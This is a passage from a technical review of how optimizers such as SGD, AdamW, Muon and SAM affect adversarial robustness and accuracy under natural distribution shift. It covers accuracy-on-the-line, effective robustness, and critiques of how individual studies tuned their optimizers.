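On WRN-34-10, scaling the learning rate with the batch size prevented most of the accuracy loss caused by a larger batch. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. When the learning rate was also raised fourfold, accuracy was 55.49%.

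### Muon and SAM

Yan and colleagues added Muon to the comparison. For each batch, they picked either an L-infinity or an L1 attack at random. They then counted a test image as robust only if the network withstood L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, which they call union accuracy. Each cell gives SGD / AdamW / Muon in percent. The first five rows are CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint:

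| Network | Clean | Union, best checkpoint | Union, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 79.21 / 66.26 / 77.48 | 40.37 / 36.53 / 39.27 | 35.07 / 32.38 / 37.83 |
| WRN-34-10 | 78.19 / 75.43 / 73.27 | 37.74 / 37.15 / 37.89 | 31.36 / 34.99 / 37.09 |
| WRN-34-20 | 75.35 / 72.39 / 76.41 | 36.51 / 34.65 / 39.15 | 33.26 / 34.63 / 11.10 |
| ViT-B | 66.35 / 27.22 / 61.53 | 29.62 / 12.02 / 27.03 | 24.80 / 13.53 / 19.15 |
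| ViT-L | 69.87 / 26.52 / 63.85 | 32.50 / 11.23 / 28.18 | 26.64 / 10.59 / 21.64 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 56.02 / 42.43 / 48.44 | 20.17 / 2.49 / 16.21 | 7.76 / 6.35 / 2.50 |

At the best checkpoint, SGD had the highest robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18, both vision transformers and ImageNet. Muon had a clear lead only on WRN-34-20, the larger of the two wide ResNets. AdamW had the lowest robust accuracy everywhere, but it was also much less accurate on clean images in most settings. On PreActResNet-18, its clean accuracy was 13 points below SGD's, but it kept 55% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 51% for SGD. AdamW trained a worse classifier there, but this result doesn't show that it is less robust at equal clean accuracy.

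The optimizers don't seem to have been tuned separately. The paper lists one initial learning rate for all convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (1.0), one for transformers (0.001) and one weight decay (0.0005), and describes no separate search for each optimizer. The settings did differ by optimizer in two cases. On ViT-L, AdamW got a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay but still failed, and on ImageNet, SGD used a learning rate of 1.0 while Muon and AdamW used 0.0001.

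A learning rate of 1.0 would be far too high for AdamW, and other results suggest poor tuning. With L-infinity attacks alone, AdamW reached 65.18% clean accuracy on PreActResNet-18, whereas Pang and colleagues got 81.68% with AdamW on a similar network.

SGD may have had poor settings too. On WRN-34-10, again with L-infinity attacks alone, Yan and colleagues measured 44.11% adversarial accuracy for SGD and 46.71% for Muon. Pang and colleagues had reached 52.19% with SGD six years earlier, at the same radius and with higher clean accuracy. SGD's union accuracy also fell as the convolutional networks grew, although larger networks usually gain robustness from adversarial training. Muon's lead on wide ResNets is therefore a lead over a weak baseline. (The paper gives the figures 44.11% and 46.71% both for its default attack, a self-tuning version of PGD, and for AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes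 further attacks, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

Muon learned faster than SGD. On PreActResNet-18, it reached about 40% union accuracy within 10 to 15 passes, when SGD was still at 25% to 35%. But Muon doesn't prevent robust overfitting. On WRN-34-20, its union accuracy fell from 39.15% to 11.10% because the network lost most of its resistance to L1 attacks.

The evidence for SAM is stronger. On WRN-34-10, it reached 40.64% union accuracy, 2.9 points more than SGD, with nearly the same clean accuracy (78.75% against 78.19%). By the end of training, SAM had lost 0.1 points and SGD had lost 6.4. In a similar run, SAM took only 12% longer than Muon, because its extra gradient computation adds little to the ten attack steps already run on each batch. On ViT-B, SGD's best checkpoint scored higher than SAM's (29.62% against 28.04%), but SAM's last checkpoint scored higher than SGD's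 (28.99% against 24.80%).

### Muon's spectral-norm ceiling

Yan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why Muon might help. Since Muon's updates have singular values of about 1, each can add at most about $\eta$ to a weight matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value), while weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of it:

$$\|W_{t+1}\| \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W_t\| + \eta(1+\varepsilon)$$

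Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of Muon's approximation. The two effects balance at $(1+\varepsilon)/\lambda$, so the norm cannot exceed this value unless it starts above it. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the limit is about 2,200.

The largest norms in the experiments were between 1 and 55, so they never reached the ceiling. The ceiling is also too loose to give a useful certificate, which is a proof that no attack within some radius can succeed. Yan and colleagues derive a certificate by multiplying the ceilings of all layers, as in the Lipschitz bound of Ma and colleagues. For a plain 18-layer network, an image would need a logit margin above $10^{60}$ to be provably safe at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Even if every layer had a norm of 5, the margin would have to be about $10^{13}$. Yan and colleagues describe their result as a statement about stable training, not a usable certificate.

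The ceiling on the weights' spectral norm doesn't set Muon apart from AdamW as sharply as they suggest. AdamW moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ at most, so an update to an $m \times n$ matrix has a spectral norm of at most about $\eta\sqrt{mn}$, and weight decay therefore imposes a ceiling under AdamW too, though a higher one. Smaller norms also didn't go with more robustness. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest norms and the lowest adversarial accuracy.

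### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Wu and colleagues' adversarial weight perturbation adds SAM's uphill step to adversarial training, using the loss on the attacked images. Each layer's weights shift by at most a small fraction of their size, typically 0.5%, so rescaling the layers makes no difference. The step adds about 8% to training time.

On CIFAR-100, it raised the best accuracy under PGD from 27.22% to 30.71% and the final accuracy from 20.82% to 30.28%, which almost eliminated robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.60% to 54.04%, but clean accuracy fell by half a point. With TRADES, both AutoAttack accuracy and clean accuracy improved.

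Flatness explains only part of these gains. Adversarial accuracy on test images equals accuracy on attacked training images minus the gap between the two. Wu and colleagues found that flatness goes with a smaller gap. Of the methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the most robust network, because it ended training when the network correctly classified only about 60% of attacked training images. Large enough random weight shifts also flattened the loss, but they made training so difficult that robustness fell.

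In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between robustness and flatness measured with random weight changes. The correlation was 0.54 with worst-case changes, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue didn't correlate with robustness.

Much of the link between flatness and adversarial robustness seems to reflect robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues sorted training methods into three groups by adversarial accuracy at the end of training. The most robust group had much flatter solutions than the least robust group, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.7 points higher. With early stopping, the gap shrank to 0.8 points.

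Stutz and colleagues also found that switching to Adam or to smaller batches improved robustness, although the loss around the solution didn't look flatter. This seems to contradict Pang and colleagues, but they didn't stop early in that comparison. Their SGD baseline lost 8.2 points to robust overfitting, so an optimizer whose best checkpoint was less robust than SGD's could still be more robust at the end of training.

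## Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

Two networks with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy often have almost equal accuracy on new data from a different source, although their accuracy under adversarial attack can differ greatly. Researchers can therefore use ID accuracy to predict a model's accuracy on the new data, then check whether the model does better than predicted. This pattern holds for many distribution shifts but not all. Where it doesn't hold, the optimizer can affect robustness more.

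### A line across thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their ID accuracy with their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different source. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line after a probit transform of both accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

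Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transform turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33, so it stretches out differences near 100%. The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ depend on the two datasets. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
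|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, images from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
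| FMoW, satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photos | New cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photos | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy can drop under a distribution shift even when the fit is good. A standard ResNet loses 8 to 9 points of accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, but the drop is predictable from the fit.

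Optimizers can also differ slightly even when $R^2$ is high, because the models range from very poor to very good. If the transformed OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.6 and $R^2$ is 0.995, models deviate from the line by about 0.04 on the transformed scale, or 1.2 percentage points at an accuracy of 80%. Miller and colleagues allow deviations of 1 point when they conjecture that the line holds for CIFAR-10.1.

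### Which settings they varied

For CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues used 13 families of convolutional networks, including ResNet, DenseNet, VGG and MobileNet. They also used older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression. Both kinds of model followed the same line. They then varied the training of ResNets more systematically:

| Setting | Values |
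|---|---|
| Depth | 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 10 |
| Momentum | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Weight decay | 0.00001 to 100,000 |
| Training length | Every pass from 1 to 350 |
| Training images | 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 available |

All of these changes moved networks along the line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2. The results were similar on CINIC-10, artificial fog and FMoW.

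The experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that tuning the learning rate, momentum or weight decay rarely changes robustness to these shifts, but the evidence on the choice of optimizer is much weaker. They used Adam for the neural networks on FMoW and iWildCam, and SGD with momentum on YCB-Objects, and they report no comparison of SGD and Adam on the same data. They also don't include batch size among the settings they list for the ResNets.

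### Measuring effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had earlier used such a line to define effective robustness. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with ID accuracy $x$ reach, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

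They fitted the line with a logit transform, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which gives similar results to the probit. With the probit, the baseline is $\beta(x) = \Phi(a\,\Phi^{-1}(x)+b)$.

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5. An ID accuracy of 90% then predicts an OOD accuracy of 78.3%, and 92% predicts 81.7%. Now suppose one optimizer produces a network with 90% ID and 78.3% OOD accuracy, and another produces one with 92% ID and 81% OOD accuracy. The second network is 2.7 points more accurate on the shifted data, but its effective robustness is −0.7 points because its OOD accuracy is below the predicted 81.7%.

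In this example, each extra point of ID accuracy near 90% corresponds to roughly 1.7 more points of OOD accuracy. An optimizer can therefore lead by more on OOD data than on ID data without changing effective robustness.

Effective robustness can also be misleading on its own. Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier can rise above the line by mixing good predictions with random guesses. If the network with 90% ID and 78.3% OOD accuracy guessed at random among ten classes for half its answers, its ID accuracy would fall to 50% and its OOD accuracy to 44.2%. The baseline OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy is only 30.9%, so this much worse classifier would have an effective robustness of 13.3 points.

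To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. In this case it is −34.1 points. A useful intervention should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

### Why the points can form a line

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the line appears. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Inputs are normally distributed around $y\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has the accuracy:

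$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\Big(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma}\Big)$$

In the shifted data, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\beta$ is now a fixed number, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Putting these into the same formula gives:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

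In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term is small and the classifiers lie close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The optimizer makes little difference because the training data contain no information about $\Delta$, so no optimizer can systematically avoid it.

In their simulation, with 100,000 dimensions, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.032$, the last term has an absolute value below 0.14 with at least 95% probability. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should therefore have an OOD accuracy between about 78% and 85%.

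The argument fails if someone picks $\Delta$ to harm a particular classifier. A shift against $\theta$ only 3% as long as the random one would lower that classifier's OOD accuracy from 81.5% to 66.4%. This is why the line doesn't extend to adversarial attacks. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks keep 0% to 10% accuracy, while adversarially trained ones can reach about 65%.

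### Noise breaks the line

The line also fails if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs within each class and $s^2$ the variance of the added noise. The noise divides a classifier's probit accuracy by:

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{s^2\,\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}$$

This factor depends on which directions the classifier relies on. Suppose two classifiers both have 90% ID accuracy, but one uses a direction with variance 1/2 and the other a direction with variance 1/200. Adding noise with variance 1/8 lowers the first to 87.4% and the second to 59.9%. If the shift instead multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a constant, both lose the same amount of accuracy, and ID and OOD accuracy again fall on a line.

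Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 with equal noise in all directions and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

This helps reconcile the line with Ma and colleagues' noise tests, in which SGD was more robust than Adam and RMSProp. Those tests used equal noise in all directions, a shift where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly. An optimizer that puts more weight on low-variance directions could lower accuracy under such noise while affecting CIFAR-10.1 accuracy much less.

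### Tissue from a new hospital

The best-known natural shift without a clean line is Camelyon17, in which a model has to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. They tried several ways to reduce the spread:

| Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.40 |
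| Averaged over ten seeds | 0.39 |
| Averaged, with early stopping on ID data | 0.77 |
| Averaged, with early stopping on data from another hospital | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Trained with random colour changes | 0.77 |
| Trained with random colour changes, then averaged | 0.95 |

Averaging over random seeds left $R^2$ almost unchanged, so seeds alone don't explain the spread. The colour changes address the shift directly because they imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. They also raised average OOD accuracy. The effect of early stopping suggests that training length matters here, unlike on CIFAR-10.

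Part of the spread may come from the test set. All the OOD images come from ten slides, so many are similar, and a model that fails on one tends to fail on others. When Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10.2 test set with altered copies of a few images, the models' accuracies followed the line much less closely. Using similar images in the training set had a much smaller effect.

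These exceptions also explain how the linear trend is consistent with the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found. The less predictable shifts include some of the corruptions they studied and the shift in their retinal photographs.

### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

If a cue is helpful in training but misleading after the shift, relying on it more raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Suppose an object's shape predicts the right label 85% of the time everywhere, while its background does so 95% of the time in training and 60% after the shift. A model that uses the background for a random fraction $q$ of images and the shape for the rest has an ID accuracy of $85 + 10q$ percent and an OOD accuracy of $85 - 25q$ percent. Each one-point gain in ID accuracy therefore comes with a 2.5-point drop in OOD accuracy.

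Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in practice. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, more epochs raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern became much clearer when they trained 24 last layers at once with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

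Teney and colleagues also showed how researchers can miss the reversal. When they kept only the layers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Selecting models by ID accuracy hides the reversal in the same way because it discards models with somewhat lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. They found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

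A fair comparison of optimizers shouldn't use the shifted data to select models, but selecting by ID accuracy has this drawback. Reporting both ID and shifted accuracy throughout training would show whether there is a trade-off between them, without using the shifted data for selection.

Wrong training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was made a spurious cue for the label. The networks varied in architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With label noise added at a probability of 0.5, networks trained until they fitted every label had lower OOD accuracy when their ID accuracy was higher. When early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower networks prevented training from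 fitting every noisy label, the relationship stayed positive, though weaker than with correct labels.

Their explanation for linear models resembles the private-features example. To fit wrong labels, a classifier puts small weights on many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. These weights may do little harm on ordinary test data, but a shift can move all the nuisance features at once. Suppose the classifier uses $k$ of them, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. If the shift moves them by at least $\gamma$ on average against the weights, with random variation $\sigma$, and no positive score exceeds $C$, then for an example with a positive score:

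$$\Pr(\text{the shift flips the prediction}) \ge 1 - \exp\Big(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\Big)$$

The bound applies when $k\tau\gamma$ is at least $C$. With weights of 0.01, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, it guarantees nothing for 400 nuisance features, but guarantees a probability of at least 92% for 500 and 99.9% for 600. More data can make this worse, because if the rate of wrong labels stays constant, a larger training set has more of them to memorize. In a synthetic experiment with label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

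Optimizers and hyperparameters can therefore affect OOD accuracy indirectly. Under a fixed training budget, a model trained with a faster optimizer or weaker weight decay is more likely to fit the wrong labels completely.

### Do benchmarks with a clean line test for spurious cues?

If spurious cues can reverse the trend, a clean line might mean that a benchmark hardly tests for them, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They argue that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful changes in spurious cues that they are meant to test, which is why ordinary training often does best on them.

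Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with a model that learns from photos of cows on grass and camels on sand and then classifies every animal on grass as a cow. A new test set collected the same way would again show cows mostly on grass, so the model would do well on it.

A strong linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy can also hide failures on part of the shifted data. Suppose a model with higher ID accuracy improves from 60% to 85% on 600 shifted images but drops from 60% to 50% on 400 others. Its overall OOD accuracy still rises from 60% to 71%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method to search for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted data, on which higher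 ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy. Such a search could turn up some subsets by chance, but they report that the images in theirs have a coherent meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The line is therefore consistent with the earlier results on spurious cues. In the Colored MNIST experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, the learning rate had a large effect on accuracy once colour no longer predicted the label, but it could hardly have changed ID accuracy. Those networks would form a nearly vertical line on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy. Hyperparameters may matter little for a re-collected CIFAR-10 but a great deal when a cue no longer predicts the label.

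### Training data as the main source of effective robustness

Taori and colleagues looked for models above the line among 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, even when they helped against synthetic ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points.

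More data didn't always improve effective robustness. Two models trained on the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points. Adding training images from the same source, as Miller and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, only moves models along the line. In the Gaussian model, data from another source can help because it may contain information about the direction of the shift.

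Adversarial training also put models above the line on one kind of natural shift, small changes between neighbouring video frames. Its average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. However, average relative robustness for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so adversarial training lowered their average OOD accuracy.

Miller and colleagues found one case in which a training hyperparameter shifted the line. On iWildCam, pretrained networks fine-tuned with weight decay lay above the line for those fine-tuned without it. Weight decay therefore increased effective robustness, but the networks that scored best on both old and new cameras were fine-tuned without it.

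### The baseline when training data differ

CLIP and similar models had the largest apparent gains in effective robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that much of this gain comes from using ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set, although these models were not trained on ImageNet.

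Which of two models looks more robust can depend on which dataset is treated as in-distribution (ID). Suppose models A and B each score 80% on photos from their own training source and 60% on photos from the other's, and both score 71% on sketches. If a researcher treats A's source as ID, B looks more robust because it matches A on sketches despite its lower ID accuracy, and the result reverses if the researcher uses B's source. Shi and colleagues found this kind of reversal when they compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos.

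Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy on both sources, $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. The table shows average effective robustness on four shifted versions of ImageNet, in percentage points. LAION is another collection of captioned web images:

| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as the only ID test | Both sources as ID tests |
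|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

For the models in the LAION comparison, the average prediction error on artistic renditions of objects fell from 9.23 points to 1.32. Some gaps remained for models that Shi and colleagues did not use to fit the plane. For instance, OpenCLIP models trained on LAION did 7.5 points better on these renditions than predicted.

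Much of CLIP's seemingly special robustness therefore reflects what its training data cover. Its OOD accuracy is still real, since a model that has seen more kinds of images can do better on them.

Optimizer comparisons can use the usual baseline, which uses a single in-distribution (ID) test, if all models are trained on the same data. If the pretrained models also differ in their training data, the baseline needs an ID test for each dataset. Outsiders cannot build a matching ID test for models whose training data is private.

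### Language models

Language models show a similar pattern in their losses. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models from different points in training. They found that the loss on one dataset, $L_x$, predicts the loss on another, $L_y$, through a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

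The constants $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ describe the curve. The test tasks were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the test loss measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture moved it very little, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text in a different way. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens:

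| Pretraining data | Average validation loss, Llama / Mamba | Average test loss, Llama / Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 3.58 / 3.63 | 4.04 / 3.88 |
| C4, general web pages | 3.58 / 3.61 | 4.78 / 4.75 |
| The Pile, mixed sources, without copyrighted text | 3.41 / 3.41 | 4.68 / 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, but their test losses differ by 0.74. When models with different architectures are trained on the same data, their test losses differ by at most 0.16.

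Optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only a few:

- learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.003
- weight decay of 0.1 and 0.033
- a cosine schedule and one that holds the learning rate constant before lowering it

They also tried Adam but left those runs out because most didn't converge. The result therefore covers AdamW with common settings and doesn't show whether SGD or Muon would follow the same curve. They also note that unusual training methods might change the curve. In earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues, growing a model's depth during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy on other tasks.

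One could test Muon by plotting loss on clean text against loss on text with typos for many checkpoints of GPT-2 models like those of Ruan and colleagues. If the Muon and AdamW checkpoints fell on a single curve, Muon's advantage on typos would come only from its lower loss on clean text.

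## Optimizer and fine-tuning choices under natural distribution shift

Naganuma and colleagues used more than 20,000 trained models to compare SGD and Adam on the same data, which Miller and colleagues had not done. They concluded that non-adaptive optimizers (SGD, with or without momentum) reach higher out-of-distribution accuracy than Adam and RMSProp when in-distribution accuracy is equal. Some of the accuracy gaps they found are too large to be noise, but the largest may come from hyperparameter tuning. However, AdamW often does better than SGD for fine-tuning modern pretrained networks.

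### Five optimizers on twelve tasks

The study tests plain SGD, SGD with momentum, Nesterov momentum (a variant that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights), RMSProp and Adam. It uses seven image datasets from DomainBed, where one domain appears only at test time, and two text datasets from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. It also uses the Backgrounds Challenge, which tests ImageNet networks on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other photos. Two repeats with other networks bring the total to 12 tasks.

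A Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to pick the next settings to try, tuned each optimizer for high ID accuracy. The table compares OOD accuracy in three ways. The first takes the best model of each family, chosen on the test domain (oracle selection). The second takes the best optimizer in each family and averages its ten models with the highest ID validation accuracy. The third groups models into ten bins by ID accuracy and averages all models in the highest bin.

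| Task | What changes | Best model, non-adaptive / adaptive | Top ten by ID accuracy, non-adaptive / adaptive | Top ID bin, momentum / Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Image style | 89.55% / 89.30% | 85.60% / 82.36% | 78.58% / 70.86% |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 99.43% / 99.29% | 98.32% / 96.76% | 96.81% / 94.49% |
| OfficeHome | Image style | 65.01% / 63.82% | 62.65% / 60.09% | 60.38% / 57.74% |
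| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 63.21% / 62.31% | 46.84% / 44.48% | 42.22% / 40.76% |
| DomainNet | Image style | 62.24% / 58.48% | 58.19% / 55.67% | 57.40% / 56.05% |
| RotatedMNIST | Rotation | 95.41% / 96.40% | 93.09% / 95.76% | 87.84% / 94.43% |
| ColoredMNIST | Meaning of colour | 40.56% / 89.30% | 10.40% / 10.08% | 12.86% / 16.12% |
| Backgrounds Challenge | Background | 80.09% / 77.90% | 78.99% / 75.55% | 74.98% / 69.14% |
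| Amazon-WILDS | Reviewers | 54.66% / 53.33% | 54.13% / 52.44% | 52.20% / 51.32% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Demographic group | 60.07% / 46.82% | 50.40% / 33.13% | 44.79% / 23.55% |
| ColoredMNIST, ResNet-20 | Meaning of colour | 33.50% / 31.47% | 11.00% / 10.09% | 19.62% / 21.70% |
| PACS, vision transformer | Image style | 91.80% / 91.26% | 90.28% / 90.05% | 87.07% / 85.17% |

The paper reports that momentum SGD beat Adam on 11 of 12 tasks at high in-distribution accuracy, but its tables show momentum SGD leading on 9 tasks in the top bin. The figure of 11 holds only in the top-ten comparison between the best non-adaptive optimizer and the best adaptive one.

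### Which gaps exceed the noise?

The best PACS models differ by 0.25 points, which is weak evidence because changing the seed moved Adam's PACS score by almost 6 points. On Amazon-WILDS, Nesterov momentum averaged 53.9% over three seeds and Adam averaged 52.9%. This lead is also weak evidence, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points.

Naganuma and colleagues tested seeds only on these two datasets. Elsewhere, the best available yardstick is the spread among the top ten models, which reflects differences in settings as well as seeds. By that rough standard, the non-adaptive lead is clear on three tasks:

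- OfficeHome, with a gap of 2.6 points and standard deviations of about 1
- the Backgrounds Challenge, with a gap of 3.4 points and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5
- CivilComments, with a gap of 17.3 points and standard deviations of 1.5 and 5.9

Adaptive optimizers lead just as clearly on RotatedMNIST, by 2.7 points. On DomainNet, Nesterov momentum beats Adam by 2.5 points but ordinary momentum beats it by only 0.3, so the results don't clearly separate adaptive from non-adaptive optimizers. On TerraIncognita, scores vary far more among the top ten models than between optimizers.

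The PACS result also depends on the training objective. In a separate comparison, momentum SGD led Adam by 3.1 points with ordinary training. With three objectives designed for domain shifts, its lead was 0.0, 0.2 and 0.9 points.

### Why adaptive methods win on ColoredMNIST

On ColoredMNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images but in 10% of test images, so a network that uses only colour scores 10% on the test domain. One that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 85%, because a random 15% of labels are wrong.

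Naganuma and colleagues attribute the adaptive methods' lead under oracle selection to overfitting. Adam memorized the training images, including those with wrong labels, and SGD did not. Memorizing doesn't help a network learn shape, but it can make its predictions on new images closer to random, which raises accuracy from 10% toward 50%.

RMSProp's best score, 89.30%, is above the 85% ceiling for a network that uses only shape. A network that always predicted the opposite of the class each colour is associated with in training would score 90% in the test domain and 10% to 20% in the training domains. The model that scored 89.30% probably did something close to this.

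Naganuma and colleagues also report that Adam's advantage reverses with a ResNet-20, but they compare the top-bin average for one network with the top-ten average for the other. Adam leads in the top bin with both networks.

### The conflict over CivilComments

On CivilComments, Vasudeva and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with Adam ahead of SGD by 26 points. Both studies measure accuracy on the worst demographic group, but they differ in most other respects:

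| | Naganuma and colleagues | Vasudeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | DistilBERT, a compressed BERT | BERT |
| Adam's learning rate | Searched from 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.00001, chosen over 0.00002 |
| SGD's learning rate | Searched from 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.001 only |
| Momentum | Searched from 0 to 0.99999 | 0, chosen over 0.9 |
| Trials | 543 to 594 per optimizer | A few settings per optimizer |
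| Selection | Best score on test data | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Worst group, SGD | 51.66%, or 57.69% with momentum | 43.72% |
| Worst group, Adam | 46.82% | 69.64% |

The difference in selection can't explain the conflict. When Naganuma and colleagues selected by validation accuracy instead, Adam fell even further behind.

Tuning is a more likely explanation, since each optimizer performed much better in the study where it beat the other. The Adam learning rate that worked for Vasudeva and colleagues is at the very bottom of the range that Naganuma and colleagues searched. If their search first sampled that range evenly on a linear scale, fewer than 1% of those initial candidates would have been below 0.0001. Most of the Adam runs may therefore have used steps too large for a pretrained language model. Naganuma and colleagues checked their Adam results against published ones for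 DomainBed, but not for WILDS.

The learning rate schedule matters as well. Momentum SGD's lead in the first study ranged from 3.1 to 12.1 points across eight schedules.
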